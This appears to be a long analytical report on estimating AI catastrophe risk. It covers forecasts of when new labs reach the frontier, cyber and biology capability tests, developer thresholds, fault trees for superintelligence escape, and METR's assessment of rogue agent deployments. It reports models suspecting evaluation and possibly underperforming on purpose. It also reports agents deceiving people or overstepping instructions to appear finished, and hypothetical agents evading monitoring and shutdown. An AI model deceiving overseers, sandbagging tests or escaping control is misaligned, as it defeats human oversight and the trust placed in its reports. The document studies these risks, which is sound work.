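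Forecasters can consider events that no formula includes, such as a founder leaving or a lease being cancelled. In August 2026, FutureSearch forecast when each of six "neolabs", young, well-funded companies with famous founders, would first have a frontier model, and it has since updated those forecasts.

The company uses AI for this work. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes such a system as a model like ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that leads it through a long research process.

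FutureSearch (2026) counts a laboratory as having a frontier model once one of its models appears, even briefly, in the top five of Artificial Analysis' index. An unreleased model also counts if credible reporting and at least one independent expert establish that it is comparable to the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The table gives the forecasts for four of the six, with 80% intervals running from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The chain uses a probability for a stated period rather than a date, so the fourth column gives a rough conversion, made by linear interpolation between the 10th percentile and the median.

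| Laboratory | Median date | 80% interval | Rough chance by end of 2030 | Median compute, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 45% | 0.29 gigawatts |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 40% | 0.12 gigawatts |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 40% | 0.9 gigawatts |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | 10% | 0.028 gigawatts |

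Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. SSI has the earliest median because it has raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026, and the two companies say the Nvidia deal will increase its compute about tenfold. It has only about 50 employees, and FutureSearch (2026) noted that by mid-November SSI had published no model, product or paper in 29 months.

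Thinking Machines has the most compute on the way, with a gigawatt of Nvidia chips due from early 2027. FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and $50B Round* gives the company a later median mainly because it puts products first and has said that Inkling wasn't meant to be the strongest model. The score required for a high place also keeps rising. By November 2026 the company's best model was about 25 points short of tenth place, and four of its six original co-founders had left.

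Reflection has about 230 employees, up from roughly 60 a year earlier, and FutureSearch expects it to hire more senior people from the leading developers than any of the other five. But it rents its main supply of chips for about $150 million a month, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Its first model, Beam 1.0, scored 30 and would have needed 54 to place fifth.

AMI Labs, founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, has the least compute of the six and has not released a model. LeCun also rejects the technical approach that all the current leaders use.

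These are one company's forecasts, and none of the frontier dates has resolved yet. The forecasts also change a lot. In August, the median for SSI was early 2029, and about three months later it had slipped by more than two years. A rumoured launch had not happened in the meantime, but that was weak evidence about SSI's research because the company had promised not to release interim products.

The chances of around 40% of reaching the top five by the end of 2030 look high, given that Meta and xAI, with far more compute, were both outside the top ten in November. But one brief appearance in the top five is enough, and Moonshot made one in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came third. FutureSearch's author expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any of the six has a serious contender, and the company has predicted superhuman AI for around 2031. If these predictions are right, most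 of the median dates fall in a period when a place in the top five may no longer mean much.

Some evidence suggests that forecasters can predict AI progress over short periods. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecast was mostly accurate for benchmarks related to AI research. But those questions concerned the field's progress over a single year, which is easier to predict than one start-up's progress over five years.

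### Why the top five is the wrong target for misuse

FutureSearch's question about the top five suits an investor who wants to know whether a laboratory can compete. It's a poor substitute for P(A), because the level needed to rank in the top five changes over time, while the level of a dangerous capability is fixed. A project can pass that fixed level years after the leaders did without ever coming near the top five.

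In early June 2026, two developers had a model above 50 on Artificial Analysis' index. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that six did by 17 July. A top-five list can't show this kind of growth because it always has five places. One developer can also hold several of those places, because the index lists a model more than once if users can run it with different amounts of reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 held three of the five in November.

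The ECI provides a similar example. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code scored 150.1 in June 2026, about the same as GPT-5, which was the world's leading model ten months earlier. By June, GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161.3. If a dangerous capability had appeared at a score of 150, Moonshot would have had it while trailing the leader by 11 points.

The two answers can be far apart, as they are for Delta. Suppose fifth place starts at 165 on the ECI and rises by 14 points a year, while Delta starts at 145. The analyst considers three possible rates of improvement for Delta.

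| Delta's gain per year | Chance | Time to pass 160 | Time to reach fifth place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 25% | 2.5 years | Never |
| 12 points | 50% | 1.25 years | Never |
| 20 points | 25% | 9 months | 3.3 years |

Suppose there is also a 20% chance that Delta closes before it builds anything better. Delta then has an 80% chance of passing 160 within three years and a zero chance of reaching the top five. Over five years, the chance of passing 160 is still 80%, and the chance of reaching the top five is 20%. The three-year chance of reaching the top five is zero because this example uses only three rates, and a real forecast would leave some chance of a surprise. An analyst who used the top-five figure for P(A) would drop Delta from a three-year estimate of misuse, even though Delta will probably have the capability for much of that time.

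A high general ranking also doesn't establish that a model has any particular dangerous skill. Kimi K3 ranked third in July, which would have met FutureSearch's definition of a frontier model, but it was well behind the leading US models in the British and American hacking tests that month.

For loss of control, where a system may have to outmatch those defending against it, a project's rank may be the better thing to forecast. The analyst would still want to know how far the project is behind the leader, because a project in fifth place could be one point behind or fifteen.

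A forecast about misuse should name a task, such as completing AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones in at least half of all runs, and let the evaluators decide how to test for it. A score on a composite index is less suitable because the index can change. Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' index combines nine evaluations, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and a score of 50 on that version means something different from a score of 50 in July.

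### Combining the four answers

Delta's estimated probability is 21% from the base rate, 42% from the resource model and 80% from the trend. If a panel of forecasters says 55%, the simple average of the four is about 50%, but before using that average the analyst should find out why the estimates differ so much.

The base rate doesn't account for Delta already having a model at 145. The trend does, but it assumes Delta can pay for its next models. An analyst who trusts Delta's finances might therefore give the trend 35% of the weight, the panel 30%, the resource model 25% and the base rate 10%, which results in a forecast of 57%. Leaving out the trend and averaging the other three gives 39%, so whether a method is included can matter more than its exact weight.

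Davidson initially gave a weight of 30% each to versions of his model that count years, research effort and compute, and 10% to the possibility that AGI will never arrive. He then adjusted each weight according to how well that hypothesis had predicted the lack of AGI so far.

We can do the same for Delta. Suppose that a year ago the trend method implied a 50% chance that Delta would have the capability by now, and the base rate implied 10%. Delta doesn't have it, an outcome with a probability of 0.5 under the trend method and 0.9 under the base rate. If the two started with equal weights, the trend method's weight is now 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%, and the base rate's is 64%.

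The four answers aren't independent, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than it seems. FutureSearch bases its dates partly on compute deals, benchmark scores and how new laboratories' first models usually perform, so its forecasts already use much of the same evidence as the other three methods.

### Scoring the forecasts later

One related FutureSearch forecast, made in August, seems to have resolved. It predicted when Reflection would release the weights of its flagship model, with the 10th percentile at 15 October 2026, the 25th at 25 November, the median at 25 January 2027 and the 90th at 25 October 2027. Reflection released Beam 1.0 on 16 October, one day inside the 80% interval.

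A common way to score a forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Linear interpolation between FutureSearch's percentiles gives about a 40% chance of release by the end of 2026. Since the release happened, the score is (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

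One poor score shows very little, and this one is open to dispute. In August, FutureSearch noted that only the flagship would count, not a warm-up release, and that Reflection reportedly planned a larger version for early 2027. It later counted Beam 1.0 as the flagship, but it has also described Beam 1.0 as a quick preview that Reflection trained in under four weeks. If the larger model is the real flagship, the January median could still prove very accurate. Before the event, the forecaster should write down what will count, including whether a preview release does.

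Nobody will be able to score most of the frontier dates until the 2030s, but questions that resolve sooner can show whether the reasoning is sound. FutureSearch gives Thinking Machines a 5% chance of reaching the top ten before 2028, and Reflection an 8% chance of having the best open-weight model before then. Its forecasts of each lab's compute will resolve at the end of 2028. The results will be correlated, since a slowdown at the leading developers would help all the neolabs at once, so six outcomes would provide less evidence than six independent tests.

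Some forecasts may never get a clear answer because another company could absorb the developer. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that Nvidia was in early talks to buy Reflection or invest more in it, and that one option was to take on its staff and technology without a full takeover. FutureSearch allows for such deals by moving part of the probability to very late dates or to "never". That makes sense for a question about an independent company, but "never" doesn't mean harmless, because the danger would remain if Reflection's researchers went to work for Nvidia. In that case, their work should move to Nvidia's entry in the list of projects, with a new estimate that accounts for Nvidia's resources.

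### Projects that bet on a different approach

AMI Labs works on *world models*, systems that learn to predict how an environment changes and how actions will affect it. David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence is another of the six. Silver led DeepMind's work on *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error, and he wants systems to learn from their own experience rather than from human data. FutureSearch's median forecast for Ineffable is October 2036.

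All four methods work badly for such projects. Few comparable attempts exist for a base rate, and the ones people remember tend to be successes, such as AlphaGo Zero. The compute a language model needs for a skill is a poor guide to how much a different kind of system would need. The project may also have no scores from which to extrapolate. FutureSearch acknowledges that a leaderboard of text tests can't capture AMI's work and that the first sign of success would probably come from somewhere else. The late dates for AMI and Ineffable may therefore partly reflect how long their success would take to show up in the index.

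It helps to forecast separately for the case where the project's approach works and the case where it doesn't. Suppose a laboratory's approach has a 10% chance of working, and if it does, the laboratory has a 70% chance of reaching the dangerous capability in time. If the approach fails, the laboratory has a 10% chance of switching to ordinary language models and reaching the capability in time that way. The total probability is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 16%. More than half of that comes from the case where the laboratory abandons its original approach, which a forecast about that approach alone would leave out.

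The two cases also have different warning signs. A laboratory that switches to language models will need a lot of chips and will probably show up on the usual benchmarks. If its own approach works, the first evidence may be a result in its specialist field, such as a system that learns an unfamiliar task from very little experience. SSI is even harder to monitor, because it hasn't published its approach. FutureSearch gives a 42% chance that the company will show the public nothing through 2028, so an analyst may have to rely on leaks and the judgement of outsiders who have seen its work.

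## Testing whether a system already has a dangerous capability

The forecasts for Delta concern models that nobody has built yet. Once a project has a model, evaluators can test it. If the tests clearly show that the model can carry out the attack, P(A) for that project is 100%. Failures are harder to interpret, because the evaluators may have stopped too early or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

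### From a threat to a score

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes four main things that Google DeepMind's evaluators do to test for misuse.

1. They describe a threat: who the attacker is, what the attacker can't do alone, and what the model would supply. An example is a criminal group that has got into a company's network but lacks the skill to take it over.
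2. They choose tasks that stand in for the harm, such as taking over a simulated network.
3. They try to get the model's best performance on those tasks, with no safeguards in the way.
4. They compare the score with the one they have chosen to represent the capability threshold.

If the model falls short, the developer can make an *inability* argument, that the model needs no special protection because it can't do the harm. Shah and colleagues point out that a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers did. The strength of an inability argument therefore depends on how well the third step was done.

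The second step involves a trade-off between realism and quantity. AISI uses automatically marked questions, long written tasks, simulated environments and studies of people working with and without a model. A computer can mark hundreds of answers in minutes, but knowing the answers is very different from committing the crime. A simulated network is much more realistic, but AISI had only two in May 2026.

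### Getting the model's best performance

A low token limit can make a capable model look incapable. AISI limits each attempt at its short hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always succeeded on five of the six longest tasks under this limit. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest simulated network used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit for the short tasks.

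What a model can do also depends on its *scaffold*, the program that lets it use tools and break a job into parts. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the leading models' average success on a software benchmark by almost 40%, according to AISI. A developer that tests with a basic scaffold may therefore miss capabilities that an inventive user could get from the same model a month later.

Outside testers often have little time. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model, including one without any biological safeguards. SecureBio needed that version to tell whether the model lacked a skill or was refusing to use it. The results were mixed compared with earlier models and showed no distinct jump in biological ability.

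A model may also behave differently in a test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of suspecting this than its predecessor. AISI found that models released up to October 2025 could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, but it saw no evidence that they did so unprompted. If a newer model did, its low score would be weak evidence that it lacks the capability. A high score is more reliable in this respect, because a model can't fake a success such as taking over a network.

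### What ten runs can establish

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in three of ten runs and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). The interval leaves out rates that would make this result surprising. At a rate of 7%, a model would get three or more successes about 2.5% of the time, and at 65%, it would get three or fewer about 2.5% of the time.

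Suppose the threshold is success in at least half of all runs. Mythos Preview missed it, succeeding in three out of ten, but a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would succeed in three or fewer 17% of the time. In ten-run tests, a model with a true rate of 60% would miss the threshold 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would reach it 37% of the time.

Ten failures don't prove inability either. If p is the true success rate and the runs are independent, the chance of ten straight failures is (1 − p)^10. Setting this equal to 5% gives

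p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

so a model that fails all ten runs could still have a success rate of about 26% (95% one-sided bound). At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

If a system fails a task n times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Ruling out even a 1% success rate at that confidence takes 299 straight failures. At $168 a run, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on AISI's hardest network, that would cost about $50,000. A large developer can easily afford this, and saving the money seems hard to justify when the capability could cause mass harm.

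Small samples also make it hard to rank models. AISI later tested a newer *checkpoint* (a saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better by luck about 18% of the time. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that the first version had failed to finish, which makes a real improvement more likely.

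| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
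| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The table leaves out a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, which an infrastructure fault ended early. In July 2026, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs of The Last Ones. That result is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so an analyst can't be sure from completed runs alone that Kimi K3 was worse than GPT-5.5.

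All of these intervals describe one model on one network. Twelve runs give a good idea of how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra can break into Zero Energy, but if that network has an unusual weakness, the model can exploit it in all twelve.

### How realistic the hardest test was

Zero Energy had an unusual weakness because AISI had set up a router wrongly. The models started with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. They then had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research part of the network.

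Help Net Security lists other differences between the test network and a real company's. The test network was small and had no real users or cloud services, its software updates dated from before September 2026, and AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords. Automatic protection was running on the machines, but nobody responded to its alarms.

That last gap may matter most. Irregular, a security firm that also tested GPT-6 Astra, found that it succeeded in 100% of attempts at isolated network attack tasks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks about avoiding detection, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol. OpenAI's models had improved at breaking in but hardly at avoiding detection, so their results on an unmonitored network probably overstate how well they would do against a good security team.

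AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models did original security research that it had not seen before, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An attacker who can choose the victim could pick one of those weaker networks.

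### Who has crossed which threshold

OpenAI's safety policy has two main capability levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, OpenAI considers a model Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

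In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach this level. In tests without the usual safeguards, it scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reports that the model also broke through a hardened browser's defences in expert-led tests.

Anthropic uses different levels for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a CB-2 model could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached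 the same conclusion, because that model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

| Level | Models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol |
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol |
| OpenAI, High in AI self-improvement | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 |
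| Anthropic, CB-2 | Not reached by Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2 |

The GPT-6.2 ratings date from November 2026 and come from OpenAI's own report, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The GPT-6 Cyber rating comes from the Indian Express article *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI had rated that model's predecessor High.

Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are missing from the table, but that doesn't mean their models fall below these levels. An analyst needs to check each developer separately, using its own reports and any outside tests.

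### Why the levels don't match across developers

OpenAI's Critical rating has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's results. In the summary of the Opus 5.5 report, Anthropic treats hacking separately from the formal thresholds, assigning it no level and stating only that it sees no sign that the model can develop new offensive capabilities. A count of Critical ratings would include four OpenAI models and no Anthropic ones, although Mythos Preview had finished both of AISI's original networks months before OpenAI first used the rating.

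Two teams that test the same model can disagree about whether it meets a definition. OpenAI's definition refers to hardened systems, and its experts reported a successful attack on a hardened browser. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings could be correct if the targets differed or if OpenAI's experts tried harder.

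Developers can also label similar models differently on the same evidence because they set different burdens of proof. In August 2026, before it had finished testing, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence gives each of two similar models a 30% chance of having a dangerous capability. A developer that adds protections unless it can rule the capability out will put its model at the higher level, while one that waits for proof will not. An analyst who reads a precautionary label as proof of arrival will overstate P(A) for the more careful developer.

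For automated AI research, the range of estimates spans the threshold. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 report found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the company's pace of development. METR later estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by about 1.9 times, possibly by as much as three times. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi cites this estimate and objects to Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. METR's figure was for a newer internal model, but thezvi considers the two reasonably close in ability. Because METR's best guess is just below two and its upper end is three, nobody could say with much confidence whether Anthropic's pace had doubled.

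Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An analyst comparing a spring model with an autumn one has to check that the same threshold applied to both, even if the same company built them.

People can also respond very differently to similar scores. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it began a programme costing more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release, an argument Epoch AI has examined. But the lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the capability is absent, because safeguards may have blocked attackers or defenders may have contained them, and both possibilities fall under later factors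 in the chain.

Some apparent differences between developers' models reflect only missing tests. AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it says in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it expects to test other developers' models in future. Until it does, the success of OpenAI's two models is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 or Google's latest Gemini would fail.

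### When high scores don't carry over to the laboratory

In biology, a test can be very different from the threat it is meant to assess. AI models first beat biologists with doctorates on AISI's open-ended questions in 2024. AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable one as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If a hypothetical 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, that would mean a success rate of about 54% with AI.

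Writing a laboratory procedure doesn't require the practical skill to carry it out. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps with the practical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of making a virus. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

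Those percentages amount to roughly four people in one group and five in the other. With such small numbers, the AI group's odds of success could be anywhere from a fifth of the other group's to three times as high (a rough 95% interval from the counts). The trial therefore doesn't rule out that AI helped. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where its rate was 69%, against 55% for the internet group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

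In AISI's study, AI clearly helped novices write a procedure, but in the trial it had at most a modest effect on whether they could carry one out. Comparing the two directly is risky because the participants, tasks and models were different. Still, an analyst who had used the written test to estimate how many more people could make a virus would probably have greatly overestimated the number. The trial used models from mid-2025, and a newer model that can guide someone through a failing experiment might help novices more.

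Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 show a similar split within one exercise, between time saved and feasibility. Teams used the model on demanding scientific projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above three out of ten for feasibility. thezvi agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but asks what score would have been enough. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell how close the next model will be to CB-2.

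### Turning a test result into a probability

Suppose an analyst gives an invented model a 50% chance of having a certain dangerous capability. If it does, the evaluators have an 80% chance of bringing it out. If it doesn't, there is a 10% chance that the test gives a false alarm, perhaps because the simulated network was too easy. The probabilities after the test are

- after a success: 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%
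- after a failure: 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or 18%
- with no test: still 50%.

Entering zero for an untested model would ignore a 50% chance that it is dangerous. If the model often detects tests and underperforms on them, so that evaluators have only a 40% chance of eliciting the capability, a failure to elicit it lowers the estimate only from 50% to 40%.

A failing result also goes out of date. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. OpenAI's results on Zero Energy went from complete failure to complete success with one new flagship model.

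## Estimating how likely each developer is to let harm happen

Two developers whose models score the same on a test like Zero Energy can still pose very different amounts of risk, mainly because they differ in P(B | A), the chance of a breach once the dangerous system exists. Analysts can estimate this chance by mapping how protections might fail, reading outside assessments of the companies, and studying past incidents.

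### Drawing the failures as a tree

A *fault tree* starts from an unwanted outcome and works backwards through the events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, traces the method to the nuclear industry, where engineers use it to find critical combinations of failures and estimate their probability. An *event tree* runs forwards from a first event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches at each safety system depending on whether that system works. The chain of arrival, breach and catastrophe is one path through a very simple event tree.

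*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for one extreme scenario, in which people build a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself until it becomes superintelligent and takes control from humanity. An *artificial superintelligence* (ASI) is AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.

Just below the catastrophe, an AND gate joins two events. The system gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to dominate the world, and it then acts unsafely. The next layer divides these two events into six conditions, which must all hold:

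1. An AI system can become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. A project builds a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so nothing stops the system from gaining the advantage.
4. People try and fail to give the system safe goals, or don't try.
5. The system doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

Further layers break down some of these conditions. Containment can fail because the developer never used any or because the system escapes it. For the fourth condition, Barrett and Baum separate attempts that rely on mathematical proof, attempts to shape the system's goals while it improves itself, and all others. Each type can fail in five ways: nobody makes the attempt, the theory is mistaken, the implementation has an error, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure can happen before or during the self-improvement, which gives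 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 boxes at the bottom of this branch.

They also marked where people could intervene. A review board, for example, could stop a risky project from building a seed AI or require the project to use containment.

"Containment" here covers the developer's own restrictions and anything the rest of society does to hold the system back. It is therefore broader than in the three-event chain, and includes parts of both breach and catastrophe.

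The tree helps separate what two developers with equal models share from what they don't. The first condition is a fact about the world, and the second is arrival. The third and fourth depend heavily on what the developer does, while the fifth and sixth depend mostly on how superintelligent systems behave. Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in their tree, so the figures below are invented, as are the two developers, Cedar and Birch.

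| Condition | Cedar | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The developer builds a seed AI | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Containment fails | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Attempts at safe goals fail | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| The system doesn't make its own goals safe | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Nothing deters it | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.43% | 3.5% |

Birch's risk is eight times Cedar's, although no single figure differs between them by more than a factor of three. If the chance in the first row were 5% instead of 50%, both risk estimates would fall tenfold and the ratio would still be eight. An analyst can therefore sometimes be more confident in the comparison between two developers than in the estimate for either one.

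That only works if the shared figures are the same for both, and if each probability accounts for the conditions above it. A company that neglects containment has probably neglected its system's goals too, so an industry average would be the wrong figure for Birch's fourth row.

### Where judgement enters the numbers

Estimating the chance of failure requires deciding how failures combine before choosing any probabilities. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail "or" if people can't contain the finished superintelligence, but their next sentence restates this with "and". "And" fits their scenario better, since either barrier would be enough to stop the system. If the barriers are independent and have a 40% and a 50% chance of failing (invented figures), the chance that containment fails is 20% with an AND gate and 70% with an OR gate. Elsewhere in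 their fault tree, they labelled two gates "AND/OR?" because it was unclear which kind was right.

The next step is to estimate the probabilities, which have to come from experts. Nuclear engineers can count how often a certain type of pump has failed, but no superintelligence has been built. The 21.5% estimate by Saeri and colleagues is a recent example of an expert estimate. Their panel judged the probability of the final outcome directly, so the average can hide disagreement about the steps leading to it. One expert might arrive at such a figure by thinking that dangerous systems are likely but well guarded, and another by thinking that they are unlikely but badly guarded.

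Asking about each branch separately would help, but it would also produce more disagreements to settle. Suppose five experts put the chance that Birch's containment fails at 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 80%. The mean is 27% and the median is 10%, so using the mean instead of the median would nearly triple Birch's total.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also considers earlier descriptions of how AI could cause a catastrophe, which typically identify the actors, capabilities and pathways involved. It finds them hard to use directly for decisions such as which protections to prioritize or where to set a risk threshold. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on tests of good behaviour,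 but it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

Developers often describe risk without giving numbers. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section with the help of some non-public material and concluded that the report didn't adequately support the claim. Even a well-supported "very low" is hard to use in a fault tree, because one reader might take it to mean 1% and another one in a million.

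### METR's assessment of four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies decided which non-public facts it could include. METR assessed companies rather than individual models so that it could repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for the next model release.

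METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives evidence about whether AI agents have the means to cause harm, drawing on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. Agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks when the work was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

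The evidence on motive was mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied. The most advanced models still reasoned through hard problems in ordinary language, so a company that reads this reasoning has a good chance of noticing a harmful plan.

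METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in early 2026, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. So the company would probably have contained a minor breach. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its conclusion is a poor basis for an estimate about models from late 2026.

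The conclusion also covers all four companies together. METR tried not to draw attention to comparisons between them, so an analyst can't use the public report to give Meta a higher or lower breach probability than Google.

### What the companies could keep back

Any participant could have left the pilot without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. Suppose six companies join such an exercise and the two with the worst monitoring drop out. The published report would cover only the four with better monitoring, and readers might take them to be typical.

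Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned such changes in the report only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it admits was subjective. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it needed a fairly strong reason to object to a redaction. In some cases, it left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

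Still, the companies had no right to approve the public report, though they had that right over some of METR's earlier work. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, dated August to October 2026. This is probably not a repeat with all four companies, because the dates match METR's assessment of Anthropic alone, published on 5 November.

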